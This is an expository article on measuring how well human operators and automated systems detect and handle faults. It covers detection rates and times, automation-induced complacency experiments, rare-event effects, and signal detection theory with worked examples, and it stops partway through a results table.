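# Performance measures for human–automation teams in fault management: failures detected, detection and compensation times, and error rates

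## Operators, automation and faults: the task being measured

Fault management means noticing that something has gone wrong in a running system, finding the cause, limiting the harm and fixing the fault. In airliners, chemical plants and power stations, a person and an automated system share this work. The automation runs the process from second to second, and the person, called the operator, watches it and steps in when necessary. Performance measures for such a team record how many faults the two catch together, how quickly, and with what mistakes. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been developing these measures since the 1960s, largely in simulators, where an experimenter can jam a valve or disable an autopilot at a chosen moment and time the response.

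### What the operator does

This arrangement is usually called supervisory control. In *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, Donmez, Pina and Cummings quote the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer controls the process through its own sensors and effectors (such as motors and valves).

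A pilot watching an autopilot is the standard example. The pilot enters a heading, an altitude or a landing approach, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the pilot reads the instruments for signs that the aircraft is departing from those settings. The problem, as Gawron (2019) points out in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, is that the person who must notice an autopilot failure has learned to rely on the autopilot. Crews of airliners such as the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 787 have more to supervise. According to *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, a report from the Dutch aerospace institute NLR, the automation in these aircraft also handles guidance, flight planning and subsystem management.

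A control-room operator does the same job for an industrial process. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students do this job in AutoCAMS, a simulator that several other research groups have used. AutoCAMS models the life-support system of a space capsule. Software keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within target ranges, and nine malfunctions, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, can push them out of range. The readings needed for a diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks to open one for ten seconds, so the computer records what each person looked at and when. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These chores make the task more realistic, since operators in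 real control rooms rarely sit waiting for a fault.

### From noticing to repair

In 1976 Curry and Gai, whose scheme Gawron summarises, divided the response to a system failure into three functions: detecting the failure, identifying it and taking corrective action. Detection means realising that something is wrong, and identification, which later authors mostly call diagnosis, means working out what it is. Curry and Gai argued that an operator can go wrong at any of the three when their understanding of the system does not match how it works.

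Corrective action consists of compensation and repair, and one can succeed without the other. Compensation keeps the process within its limits, or brings it back, while the fault is still present, and repair removes the fault. In AutoCAMS, a repair takes 60 seconds after the operator picks the right order from a menu, and the operator must control the affected subsystem by hand during that time. After a wrong order, the warning light stays red and the operator must continue manual control until a correct repair is complete.

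*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, also used AutoCAMS, but added a monitoring stage before detection and measured each stage separately. The researchers measured monitoring by how many times per minute a person inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels, and detection by the time from the alarm to the first diagnosing action. They measured diagnosis by the share of repair orders that were correct, and fault management by how many seconds the failing system spent out of range. Poor monitoring usually goes with poor detection, but they expected no such link in their experiment because a master alarm turned red at every fault, so even someone who had checked nothing could react to it.

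Operators in real control rooms do not always go through the stages in order. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, drew on engineers' own accounts of how they handle an alarm. They observe it, accept (acknowledge) it and quickly judge whether to ignore it, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate. Even engineers who suspect a deeper problem may first try a quick correction to see what happens. In Stanton's example, an alarm signals an overheated pump while the operator is busy setting up equipment further along the line. The pump may be faulty, the vessel that feeds it may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. An operator who stops the pump has compensated without diagnosing the fault, whereas one who finds the closed valve and opens it has diagnosed and repaired the fault, and then keeps checking the pump until the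 alarm will reset.

### One fault against the clock

The times in this example are invented. A valve sticks at 0 s. The pressure it controls leaves the permitted range at 20 s, the alarm sounds at 25 s and the operator notices at 32 s. At 65 s the operator orders the correct repair. The repair ends at 125 s, and the pressure is normal again at 140 s.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
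|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time, from the fault | Valve sticks (0 s) | Operator notices (32 s) | 32 s |
| Detection time, from the alarm | Alarm sounds (25 s) | Operator notices (32 s) | 7 s |
| Diagnosis time | Operator notices (32 s) | Correct repair order (65 s) | 33 s |
| Fault identification time | Alarm sounds (25 s) | Correct repair order (65 s) | 40 s |
| Repair time | Correct repair order (65 s) | Repair ends (125 s) | 60 s |
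| Out-of-target time | Pressure leaves range (20 s) | Repair ends (125 s) | 105 s |

The same operator response gives a detection time of 32 seconds if timed from the fault and 7 seconds if timed from the alarm. For the first 25 seconds, only the operator's own checking could have revealed the fault. Researchers need the 32-second time to know how long the process went unprotected, and the 7-second time to test whether the alarm is noticeable.

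Manzey and colleagues measure fault identification time from the alarm to the correct repair order, so it includes the 7 seconds of noticing as well as the 33 seconds of diagnosis. Their out-of-target measure counts only time when a fault is present, so the table stops counting at the end of the repair. Clegg and colleagues count all the time that the failing system spent outside its range, including any time after the repair, which gives 120 seconds.

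Noticing is also the only event on this timeline that a computer cannot log, so Clegg and colleagues have to infer it from the operator's first diagnosing action. If the operator noticed at 32 s but opened the first reading at 36 s, their method would put noticing 11 s after the alarm instead of 7 s.

Compensation has no row in the table because in this version the operator never brings the pressure back by hand. If the operator instead opened a bypass at 40 s, and the pressure was in range by 60 s and stayed there, out-of-target time would fall from 105 seconds to 40, while fault identification time would still be 40 seconds. An experimenter who recorded only the time to the repair order would not see that the operator had protected the process better.

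### Process faults and automation failures

An oxygen valve in the capsule sticks open, the decision aid displays that diagnosis, and the operator orders the repair. This is a process fault, because the equipment under control broke although the automation worked. If the valve leaks and the aid displays "blocked valve", there is still a process fault, but there is also an automation failure because the advice is wrong. An automation failure can also occur alone, as when an autopilot stops working in an otherwise sound aircraft. The literature uses the word "failure" for all of these, and researchers dispute which shortcomings of an automated system should count as failures.

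Performance can differ greatly depending on whether the automated aid is right, wrong or missing. In an experiment by Clegg and colleagues, 49 people dealt with process faults under all three conditions. The share of correct repair orders was 89% when the aid gave a correct diagnosis, 17% when it first gave a wrong one, and 66% when it was then missing. An average of about 57% would hide these differences. The conditions always came in the same order, so the last two figures mix the effects of practice and surprise, but the drop under wrong advice is too large to attribute to the order.

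### Degree of automation

The operator's share of the work depends on how much the automation does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provided the framework that most later work uses. Its four stages follow the steps a person goes through in handling information. For the stuck valve, information acquisition means that sensors collect the pressure readings and display them. In information analysis, software works out from the readings that the valve has stuck. In action selection, it recommends what to do, such as ordering a valve repair and reducing the inflow by hand. In action implementation, it carries out those steps itself.

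The degree of automation rises when the automation covers later stages or does more within a stage. Manzey and colleagues built three aids with increasing degrees of automation. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of recommended actions, and the third also performed the actions once the operator had confirmed them. An aid in an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues did more within the last stage, acting unless the operator vetoed it.

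*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation in simulated air traffic control, with 204 students. The lower degree highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the student to judge whether they would come too close. The higher degree moved an aircraft out of the way automatically. Both missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch unaided. With the lower degree, they had to spot an unmarked pair while assessing the marked ones, and with the higher degree, they had to spot a conflict in traffic that the software normally handled alone.

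The degree of automation also affects how to interpret a score. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, oxygen spent the least time out of range when operators used the aid that implemented actions. They note that this could be expected, because only that aid also controlled the affected subsystem. The better score reflects the performance of the operator and aid together, and is not evidence that these operators were more skilled at controlling oxygen.

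### The team as the unit

Testing an alarm on its own can show that it sounds when it should, but not whether anyone will act on it. Ignoring an alarm is one of the ordinary routes an operator can take in Stanton's model, and sometimes the sensible one. *Avoid the Domino Effect*, a trade article on alarm design in Chemical Processing, describes "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off within a short time until operators ignore them, so they may give no protection even if each warning is correct.

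An alert operator can partly make up for an alarm that misses faults. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a small study in which 24 people ran a process-control simulation with an aid that raised alarms and offered diagnoses. In training, some of them experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that this might happen. Those with the experience were less complacent about the alarm afterwards and overlooked fewer of the faults it missed, but the experience did not stop people from following wrong diagnoses.

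One also cannot measure a team's performance by testing the person alone and adding the automation's benefit. Manzey and colleagues gave all their participants one fault that the aids misdiagnosed. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 identified it correctly, while 18 of the 42 with an aid followed the wrong advice. On the ordinary faults, where the aids were right, the aided groups had done better, with about 100% correct diagnoses against 91%. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns more generally that a team can do worse than its human members would without the AI, and researchers have developed formulas for this comparison. The report also describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions that only fieldwork revealed.

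### Mission success as a measure

A human–automation team can be scored on whether it got the job done, for example whether the aircraft landed or the batch came out within specification. Donmez and colleagues call this mission effectiveness and describe it as a popular metric, but they object that a poor process can still end in success, for instance when people adapt to make up for flaws in the design. An operator who has learned that a certain alarm always comes late, and so checks the gauge every minute, will keep the success rate high, but the late alarm stays in the design and the next operator may not know about it.

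The rarity of critical events makes this worse. Donmez and colleagues note that such events are so infrequent in most fields that an operator can go through a whole career without meeting one. In a hypothetical plant where one run in 200 has a serious fault, a team that mishandles every such fault would still have a success rate of 99.5%.

Success can also be hard to define. In Stanton's pump example, the operator who stops the pump clears the alarm and can send the product through another pipe, which might work as well as opening the valve. Both responses would then get the same success score, although only the operator who opens the valve has found out what was wrong.

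Donmez and colleagues concede that a measure of the operator's workload may mean little without a measure of how the mission went. They recommend drawing on several classes of measure: mission effectiveness, automation behaviour, human behaviour, the states behind human behaviour (such as fatigue or situation awareness), and collaboration between team members. Researchers have not settled which measures to take from each class. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed the metrics in use for humans, machines and teams and found no agreed set. Measuring everything is a poor solution, because the more measures an experimenter analyses, the more likely one of them is to show a difference by chance.

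## The percentage of failures detected

The detection rate is the number of failures that the operator or team detects within the allowed time, divided by the number of failures that occurred. If ten valves stick during a session and the operator reports seven of them in time, the detection rate is 70% and the miss rate is 30%. Two laboratories can report different rates for the same behaviour because each has to decide which failures to count, how long to wait for a response, what to accept as a response and how to average the results.

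### Which failures to count

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe a flight simulation they ran for the US Navy. Gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. Software caught 14 of these malfunctions in one condition and 9 in another, which left 2 or 7 for the operator to catch. The operator's detection rate is the percentage caught of those 2 or 7, while the team's rate is the percentage caught of all 16.

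If the software detects a share r of the faults and the operator detects a share d of the rest, the team's detection rate is r + (1 − r)d. Suppose the operator detects 32% of the faults the software misses, which is roughly what one group in this simulation managed. When the software detects 14 of the 16 faults, the team detects 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.32, or 91.5%. When it detects 9, the team detects about 70%. The first team's rate is high even though its operator misses about two-thirds of the faults the software misses. If the software stops working, the team's rate is whatever the operator can detect alone.

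In ordinary operation, the denominator (the total number of failures) is often unknown, because a failure that everyone missed and that did no visible harm leaves no record. Likewise, someone reviewing AI-written code often doesn't know how many defects they missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by staging the failures, so they know how many there were.

### How long to wait, and for what

A malfunction in the Navy simulation corrected itself after ten seconds, so it counted as missed for anyone who needed longer to notice it.

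The choice of time limit can change the detection rate considerably. For example, a hypothetical operator might respond to nine of ten lasting failures, after 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 25 seconds, and never notice the tenth. The detection rate would be 30% with a limit of 5 seconds, 60% with 10 seconds and 90% with 30 seconds, so a rate published without its time limit is hard to interpret. The sensible limit is how long the process can tolerate the fault, which differs between a cabin losing pressure and a tank slowly overfilling.

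Experimenters also differ in what they accept as a sign of detection. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled simulator studies of how pilots respond to unexpected events, and accepted a button press, a spoken response or a glance. A glance is the weakest evidence of the three, because people can look straight at something unexpected without noticing it (inattentional blindness).

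In a separate experiment in the Navy report, participants had to remember small irregularities in the automation's behaviour and report them at the end of a ten-minute block. They reported 50% of the irregularities in one automated task, 40% in another and 25% in the third. These percentages depend on memory as well as noticing, so they are not comparable with a detection rate based on immediate key presses.

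### Averaging over failures or over people

With only two failures to catch in ten minutes, a participant can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. An average of 50% over many participants could mean that everyone catches about half of the failures, or that half of the participants catch all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, training or selecting operators may help more than redesigning the display. Researchers should therefore report the spread between participants as well as the average.

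When each participant faces only one failure, the detection rate is the percentage of participants who caught it. It does not show whether the same person would catch another.

The miss rate across several experiments also depends on how their results are combined. Hooey and colleagues give the example of one study with 1 miss in 5 events and another with 30 misses in 50. Adding up the events gives 31 misses in 55, or 56%, while averaging the two studies' miss rates of 20% and 60% gives 40%. Hooey and colleagues added up the events so that larger studies would count for more.

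### Watching gauges that software also watches

The best-known detection rates in this field come from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). They tested 40 people in two experiments on the flight simulation to see whether operators stop checking an automated system that always behaves the same way.

The simulation had three tasks on one screen. Two were always manual. In the tracking task, the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and in the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. A malfunction shifted a pointer off centre. Usually the software detected this, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds.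 When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge.

Parasuraman and colleagues give the details of the first experiment in the Navy report. Twenty-four adults each completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. For some, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 out of 16 malfunctions caught. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

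The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the group whose automation varied in reliability detected more failures, and after the fourth block it detected over 80% of them. The group whose automation had constant reliability stayed far below that. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from the same research effort, reports a detection rate of about 32% under unchanging automation, compared with over 75% when people did all the monitoring by hand.

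The experimenters switched the software off for the last twenty minutes. The constant-reliability group then detected a higher percentage of failures than before, but still a lower percentage than the other group.

In the second experiment, people monitored the gauges without also having to do the tracking and fuel management tasks. They detected nearly every failure, regardless of whether the software's reliability was constant or varied. So the shifted pointers were easy enough to see, and the misses resulted from combining automated monitoring with other work.

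### Is it complacency?

The researchers attributed the low rate to automation-induced complacency. NASA's incident-reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". They had predicted the result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. Software should encourage this if it misses the same number of faults in every block, but not if that number keeps changing.

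The group whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than the other participants, although all had been told to concentrate on the other two tasks. It did no worse at tracking or fuel management, and it responded to failures no more slowly. This seems to seriously weaken the explanation that the others neglected the gauges because they were following instructions and busy with the other tasks. It does not prove that they were complacent, since complacency is only inferred from the failures they missed.

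The two constant-reliability subgroups did about equally badly, although one had 7 failures to catch in each block and the other only 2. This result is harder to explain, because if people adjusted how often they checked to how often the software failed, the subgroup with 7 failures should have done better. With so few participants in each subgroup, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

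In Morrison's comparison of 8 experienced pilots with 12 non-pilots, the pilots also detected fewer malfunctions with automation (about 55%) than by hand (about 70%), although their overall detection rate was higher than the non-pilots'. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reached the same conclusion from a wider set of studies. It found complacency in both novices and experts when manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention, and simple practice did not remove it.

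A period of manual work may temporarily improve failure detection. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, some participants took over the gauges by hand for ten minutes midway through. In the next automated block, they detected about 60% of failures, compared with roughly 30% for participants who had never taken over. The gap narrowed over the following blocks, so operators would presumably need to repeat the manual work.

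### One failure in half an hour

Even the more reliable version of the Navy software missed 12 malfunctions an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each participant just one automation failure in a 30-minute session, which is closer to real conditions. Participants were more likely to catch the failure if it came early in the session than late.

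Detection dropped most steeply for people handling several complex tasks at once. Those with a single complex task did best overall, but their detection also declined somewhat. This decline qualifies the near-perfect detection in the 1993 experiment. Freeing operators from other work helps a great deal, but it may not keep them alert for a failure that occurs only after half an hour.

The design also separates the effect of time on task from the effect of experience with the software's failures. These are hard to separate when failures recur, because time and experience increase together. Here every participant was encountering a failure for the first time, whether after five minutes or twenty-five. However, each person provides only one yes-or-no answer per session.

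Psychologists call the decline in detection over time a vigilance decrement, and disagree about its cause. According to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, some theories hold that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, and others that boredom lets the mind wander. Under either explanation, a detection rate from a ten-minute test probably overstates the percentage of failures an operator will detect over a shift of several hours.

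### When failures are rare

Real automation can be far more reliable than anything in these experiments. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours and whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Nobody can test detection of failures that rare, but several lines of research have compared more common events with rarer ones.

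The evidence closest to the cockpit comes from Hooey and colleagues, who combined 26 simulator studies in which pilots met events such as an aircraft on the runway or an invalid instruction from air traffic control. Nobody had warned the pilots about these events, though all were clearly noticeable to someone looking for them. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall, with 48% missed when the event was the first they had met in the study and 29% when it was a later one.

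Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, a news release, reports a similar pattern for people watching simulated security cameras. They missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target in a still image, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe how miss rates rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters make targets rarer and change nothing else. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage experiment in which misses increased fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a shift in the response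 criterion, meaning that people demand more evidence before they report something they rarely see.

| Task | Missed when events were commoner | Missed when events were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected events in simulated flight | 29% (later events) | 48% (first event) |
| Threats on simulated security cameras | 25% | 45% (two in two hours) |
| Targets in visual search | About 10% | 30–40% or more |

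These tasks differ from supervising a machine in ways that could matter. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person moves on, whereas vigilance experiments use signals that soon disappear. A searcher can miss a target by giving up too early. An operator can also miss an abnormal gauge reading by looking elsewhere while it lasts.

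Feedback may also matter. In some search tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on spotting road hazards, rarity increased misses only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. After many confirmed "nothing there" answers, people seem to learn to expect nothing. Operators of reliable automation get something like this feedback from each uneventful shift, but that comparison is a guess that no study here tested.

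Given these results, a detection rate measured with frequent failures is probably too high for rare ones. The results do not provide a correction factor, because the size of the effect varies (an increase from 29% to 48% is much smaller than a fourfold increase) and none of the experiments tested failures nearly as rare as one in a working lifetime.

### Staging failures changes what people notice

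Adding artificial targets can itself make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Some blocks also included extra trials that always contained a target. These were scattered through the block for some students and grouped with empty trials in the middle for others. Both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary trials. In the scattered version, targets appeared in 75 of 300 trials, or 25%, instead of 10%.

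Further experiments suggested that the improvement came more from how frequent people thought the targets were than from the feedback they received. But the benefit depended on how closely the targets in the extra trials resembled the targets people were searching for. When students searched for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter was larger when that letter appeared more often in the extra trials.

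If the same holds for process faults, an operator who has just met six staged valve failures will be unusually good at spotting a seventh, but perhaps no better than usual at spotting a slow leak. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains how airports project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners catch. The resulting percentage measures detection of the fictional weapons, and is a fair estimate for real ones only to the extent that the two look alike and the screeners cannot tell which is which.

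Researchers still have good reason to stage failures. Natural failures may be too rare to wait for, and an experiment that surprises each participant only once needs many participants. More importantly, someone choosing between two displays may only need to know which has the lower miss rate, not the true rate for either. The comparison is still sound if frequent staging improves detection equally with both.

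In the figures from Hooey and colleagues, a design's effect on detection is similar for repeated and surprising events in some comparisons but not in others. In one comparison, pilots with a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned flight path as a road through the air, missed 45% of events outside the window, against 22% for pilots without it. For the first, truly surprising event, the figures were 55% and 33%. Both groups missed more, but the gap between them hardly changed, so a study using repeated events would have led to the right conclusion about the display.

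The location of the event gave a different result:

| Where the event appeared | Missed, first event | Missed, later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the instruments inside | 41% | 41% |

Pilots were much better at noticing later events outside the cockpit than later events on the instruments. This advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, for first events. Hooey and colleagues suggest that the first event on the instruments surprised pilots less because their experience of real flying had led them to expect trouble there. A designer who relied on results from the later events could put a warning in the wrong place.

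The results also depend on which studies researchers pool. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, drew on much of the same literature and also found that pilots missed 50% of truly surprising events outside the window, against 23% of merely unexpected ones. But when they compared all events by location, pilots missed 55% of those outside and 19% of those inside, whereas the other paper reported 29% outside and 39% inside. The effect of surprise therefore looks much better supported than the effect of location.

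A sensible compromise is to stage many failures but report the first one separately. Wickens and colleagues also tried to predict misses without testing more pilots. They built a computer model that simulates where a pilot looks in the cockpit and counts an event as missed if the simulated gaze does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.72 with the pooled miss rates and were never off by more than 15 percentage points. That is accurate enough to identify a poor layout, but an error of 15 points could easily hide the difference between two reasonable ones.

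### What a small number of failures can establish

Suppose that 13 of 14 people detect a failure, a rate of 93%. How low could the true rate be?

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds its lower end by asking which true rate p would produce 13 or more detections in 14 only 2.5% of the time:

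14p¹³(1 − p) + p¹⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.66.

For the upper end, it asks which rate would produce 13 or fewer detections only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p¹⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.998.

The data are consistent with a true detection rate from about 66% to 99.8%, and an operator at the lower end would miss about one failure in three.

Even if operators detect every failure in an experiment, their true miss rate may be well above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when m is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. No misses in 30 failures is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%. Supporting a claim that operators miss fewer than 1% of failures would take about 300 failures with no misses, and supporting a claim of fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000.

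Comparing designs also takes many observations. If 13 of 14 people caught a failure with one display and 10 of 14 with another, the detection rates would be 93% and 71%. Yet if the displays were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about one experiment in three. Even for the highway-in-the-sky gap for first events, 55% against 33%, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require roughly 80 pilots with each display, if each pilot met one surprise.

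Giving each person more failures increases the number of observations, but one person's results are not independent, because a more attentive operator tends to catch more of the failures. A standard correction divides the total number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of failures per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With 12 operators, 20 failures each and ρ = 0.3, the 240 observations are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones, so a confidence interval that treats all 240 as independent would be far too narrow. Even a corrected interval does not account for the difference between staged failures and real ones.

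### What the percentage leaves out

A detection rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because only the two together can separate sensitivity, the ability to tell a fault from normal operation, from readiness to report a fault. An operator who reports a fault every few seconds will detect 100% of failures but be useless. Becker and colleagues removed nine participants from their first experiment for reporting a target in more than 45% of the trials without one.

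The percentage of failures detected also does not measure response speed, beyond whether a response came before the cut-off. In the Navy simulation, a response after two seconds and one after nine both counted as detections, although the seven-second difference might matter in a real aircraft.

The percentage of failures detected also doesn't measure how well participants handle a failure after noticing it. In that simulation, detecting a malfunction also meant dealing with it, because pressing the right key immediately returned the pointer to the centre. In AutoCAMS, however, a participant can respond to the alarm at once but order the wrong repair and leave the oxygen out of range.

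## False alarms and the ability to tell a fault from normal operation

Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate an operator's sensitivity and response criterion from the rates of detections and false alarms. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note that the theory applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together, so researchers can compare an operator, an alarm and a team on the same scale.

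### The four outcomes

Every check of the process ends in one of four ways:

| | Fault present | No fault present |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports a fault | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

The detection rate is also called the hit rate, H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of checks without a fault. If 100 of 1,000 checks contain a fault, and the operator reports 90 of those faults and raises 45 false alarms, H is 90/100, or 90%, and F is 45/900, or 5%.

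### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that at each check the operator forms an overall impression of how abnormal the process looks, represented by a single number x. Even in normal operation, x varies because gauges waver and attention drifts. In the standard version, x follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when there is no fault. A fault shifts the whole curve toward higher values of x by a distance d′ (pronounced "d-prime") without changing its shape. The operator reports a fault whenever x is above a cut-off k.

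To recover d′ from the two rates, let z(p) be the point on the standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. False alarms come from the part of the no-fault curve above k, so k = −z(F). Hits come from the part of the fault curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Combining the two gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off measured from the point halfway between the two curves, so c = k − d′/2, which works out as

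c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

When c is 0, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. An operator with a positive c is reluctant to report faults, and one with a negative c reports them readily.

Here are two hypothetical operators:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90% | 5% | 1.282 | −1.645 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Operator B | 70% | 1% | 0.524 | −2.326 | 2.85 | 0.90 |

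A's and B's detection rates differ by 20 percentage points, but their sensitivity is almost the same. The difference arises because B requires more evidence before reporting a fault. If B adopted A's criterion, B would detect about 89% of faults and raise false alarms on about 5% of normal checks, so training in reading the gauges would be the wrong remedy for B's misses. Caruso and colleagues describe a rise in misses when targets become rare, which is mostly due to a similar shift, from something like A's criterion towards B's.

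d′ cannot be computed directly from perfect scores, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, recommends a common correction that adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the total numbers of faults and normal checks. An operator who catches 10 faults out of 10 with no false alarms in 40 normal chects then gets a d′ of 3.9, while one who catches 100 out of 100 with none in 400 gets 5.6. The difference comes entirely from the length of the test, so very high values of d′ from short experiments deserve little weight.

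### When faults are rare

H and F do not tell anyone how often a report is correct. That also depends on p, the proportion of checks in which a fault is present. By Bayes' theorem,

share of reports that are true = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

The positive predictive value is the share of fault reports that are true. Suppose one in every 1,000 checks contains a fault. In 100,000 checks, operator A reports 90 of the 100 faults but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so only 1.8% of A's reports are true. Operator B reports 70 faults and raises 999 false alarms, so 6.5% of B's reports are true. If half of all checks contained a fault, 95% of A's reports would be true, even with the same sensitivity and criterion.

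Which operator is better depends on what the errors cost. A misses 20 fewer faults than B and raises 3,996 more false alarms, so A is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than about 200 false alarms. More generally, if correct responses cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to report a fault when the evidence is at least

[(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely under a fault as under normal operation. With one fault per 1,000 checks and misses 200 times as costly as false alarms, this threshold is about 5. For people as sensitive as A and B, it corresponds to a c of about 0.55, roughly midway between them.

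Parasuraman and Riley wrote in a 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect automated systems. These false alarms often occur, they wrote, because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm threshold.

The Conflict Probe, software used by American air traffic controllers, predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analysed tests of it on recorded traffic from the Washington area, with the flights shifted in time to create conflicts. Under the best settings tried, it gave timely warning of about 91% of conflicts and false alarms for only 3.5% of the other pairs of aircraft. Even so, only about one alert in five was true, up from one in ten with the earlier version, and controllers generally believed that the software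 gave too many false alerts.

### Compliance and reliance

Lowering an alarm's threshold makes it miss fewer faults but give more false alarms. It also changes how the operator responds. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not acting when it is silent. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who takes action against ice when the warning comes on is complying, while one who does nothing about ice because the warning is off is relying on it.

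In theory, compliance should depend only on how often there is a fault when the alarm sounds, and reliance only on how often there is no fault when it is silent. An alarm with A's hit and false-alarm rates multiplies the odds of a fault by 18 when it sounds (0.90/0.05) and divides them by about 9.5 when it stays silent. The operator should therefore need less evidence from the gauges to conclude that there is a fault when the alarm sounds, and more when it is silent, assuming that the alarm and the operator do not tend to make the same mistakes. An operator who knew that the alarm never missed a fault could ignore the gauges until it sounded, no matter how many false alarms it gave.

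Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. After practice, the experiment consisted of 80 30-second trials, half of which contained a failure.

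One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that spoke a warning at each failure. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid detected all 40 failures but also gave warnings on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but detected only 8 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told these two groups which kind of error to expect.

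| Aid | d′ of operator with aid | Time to report a failure | Time when the aid correctly sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | n/a |
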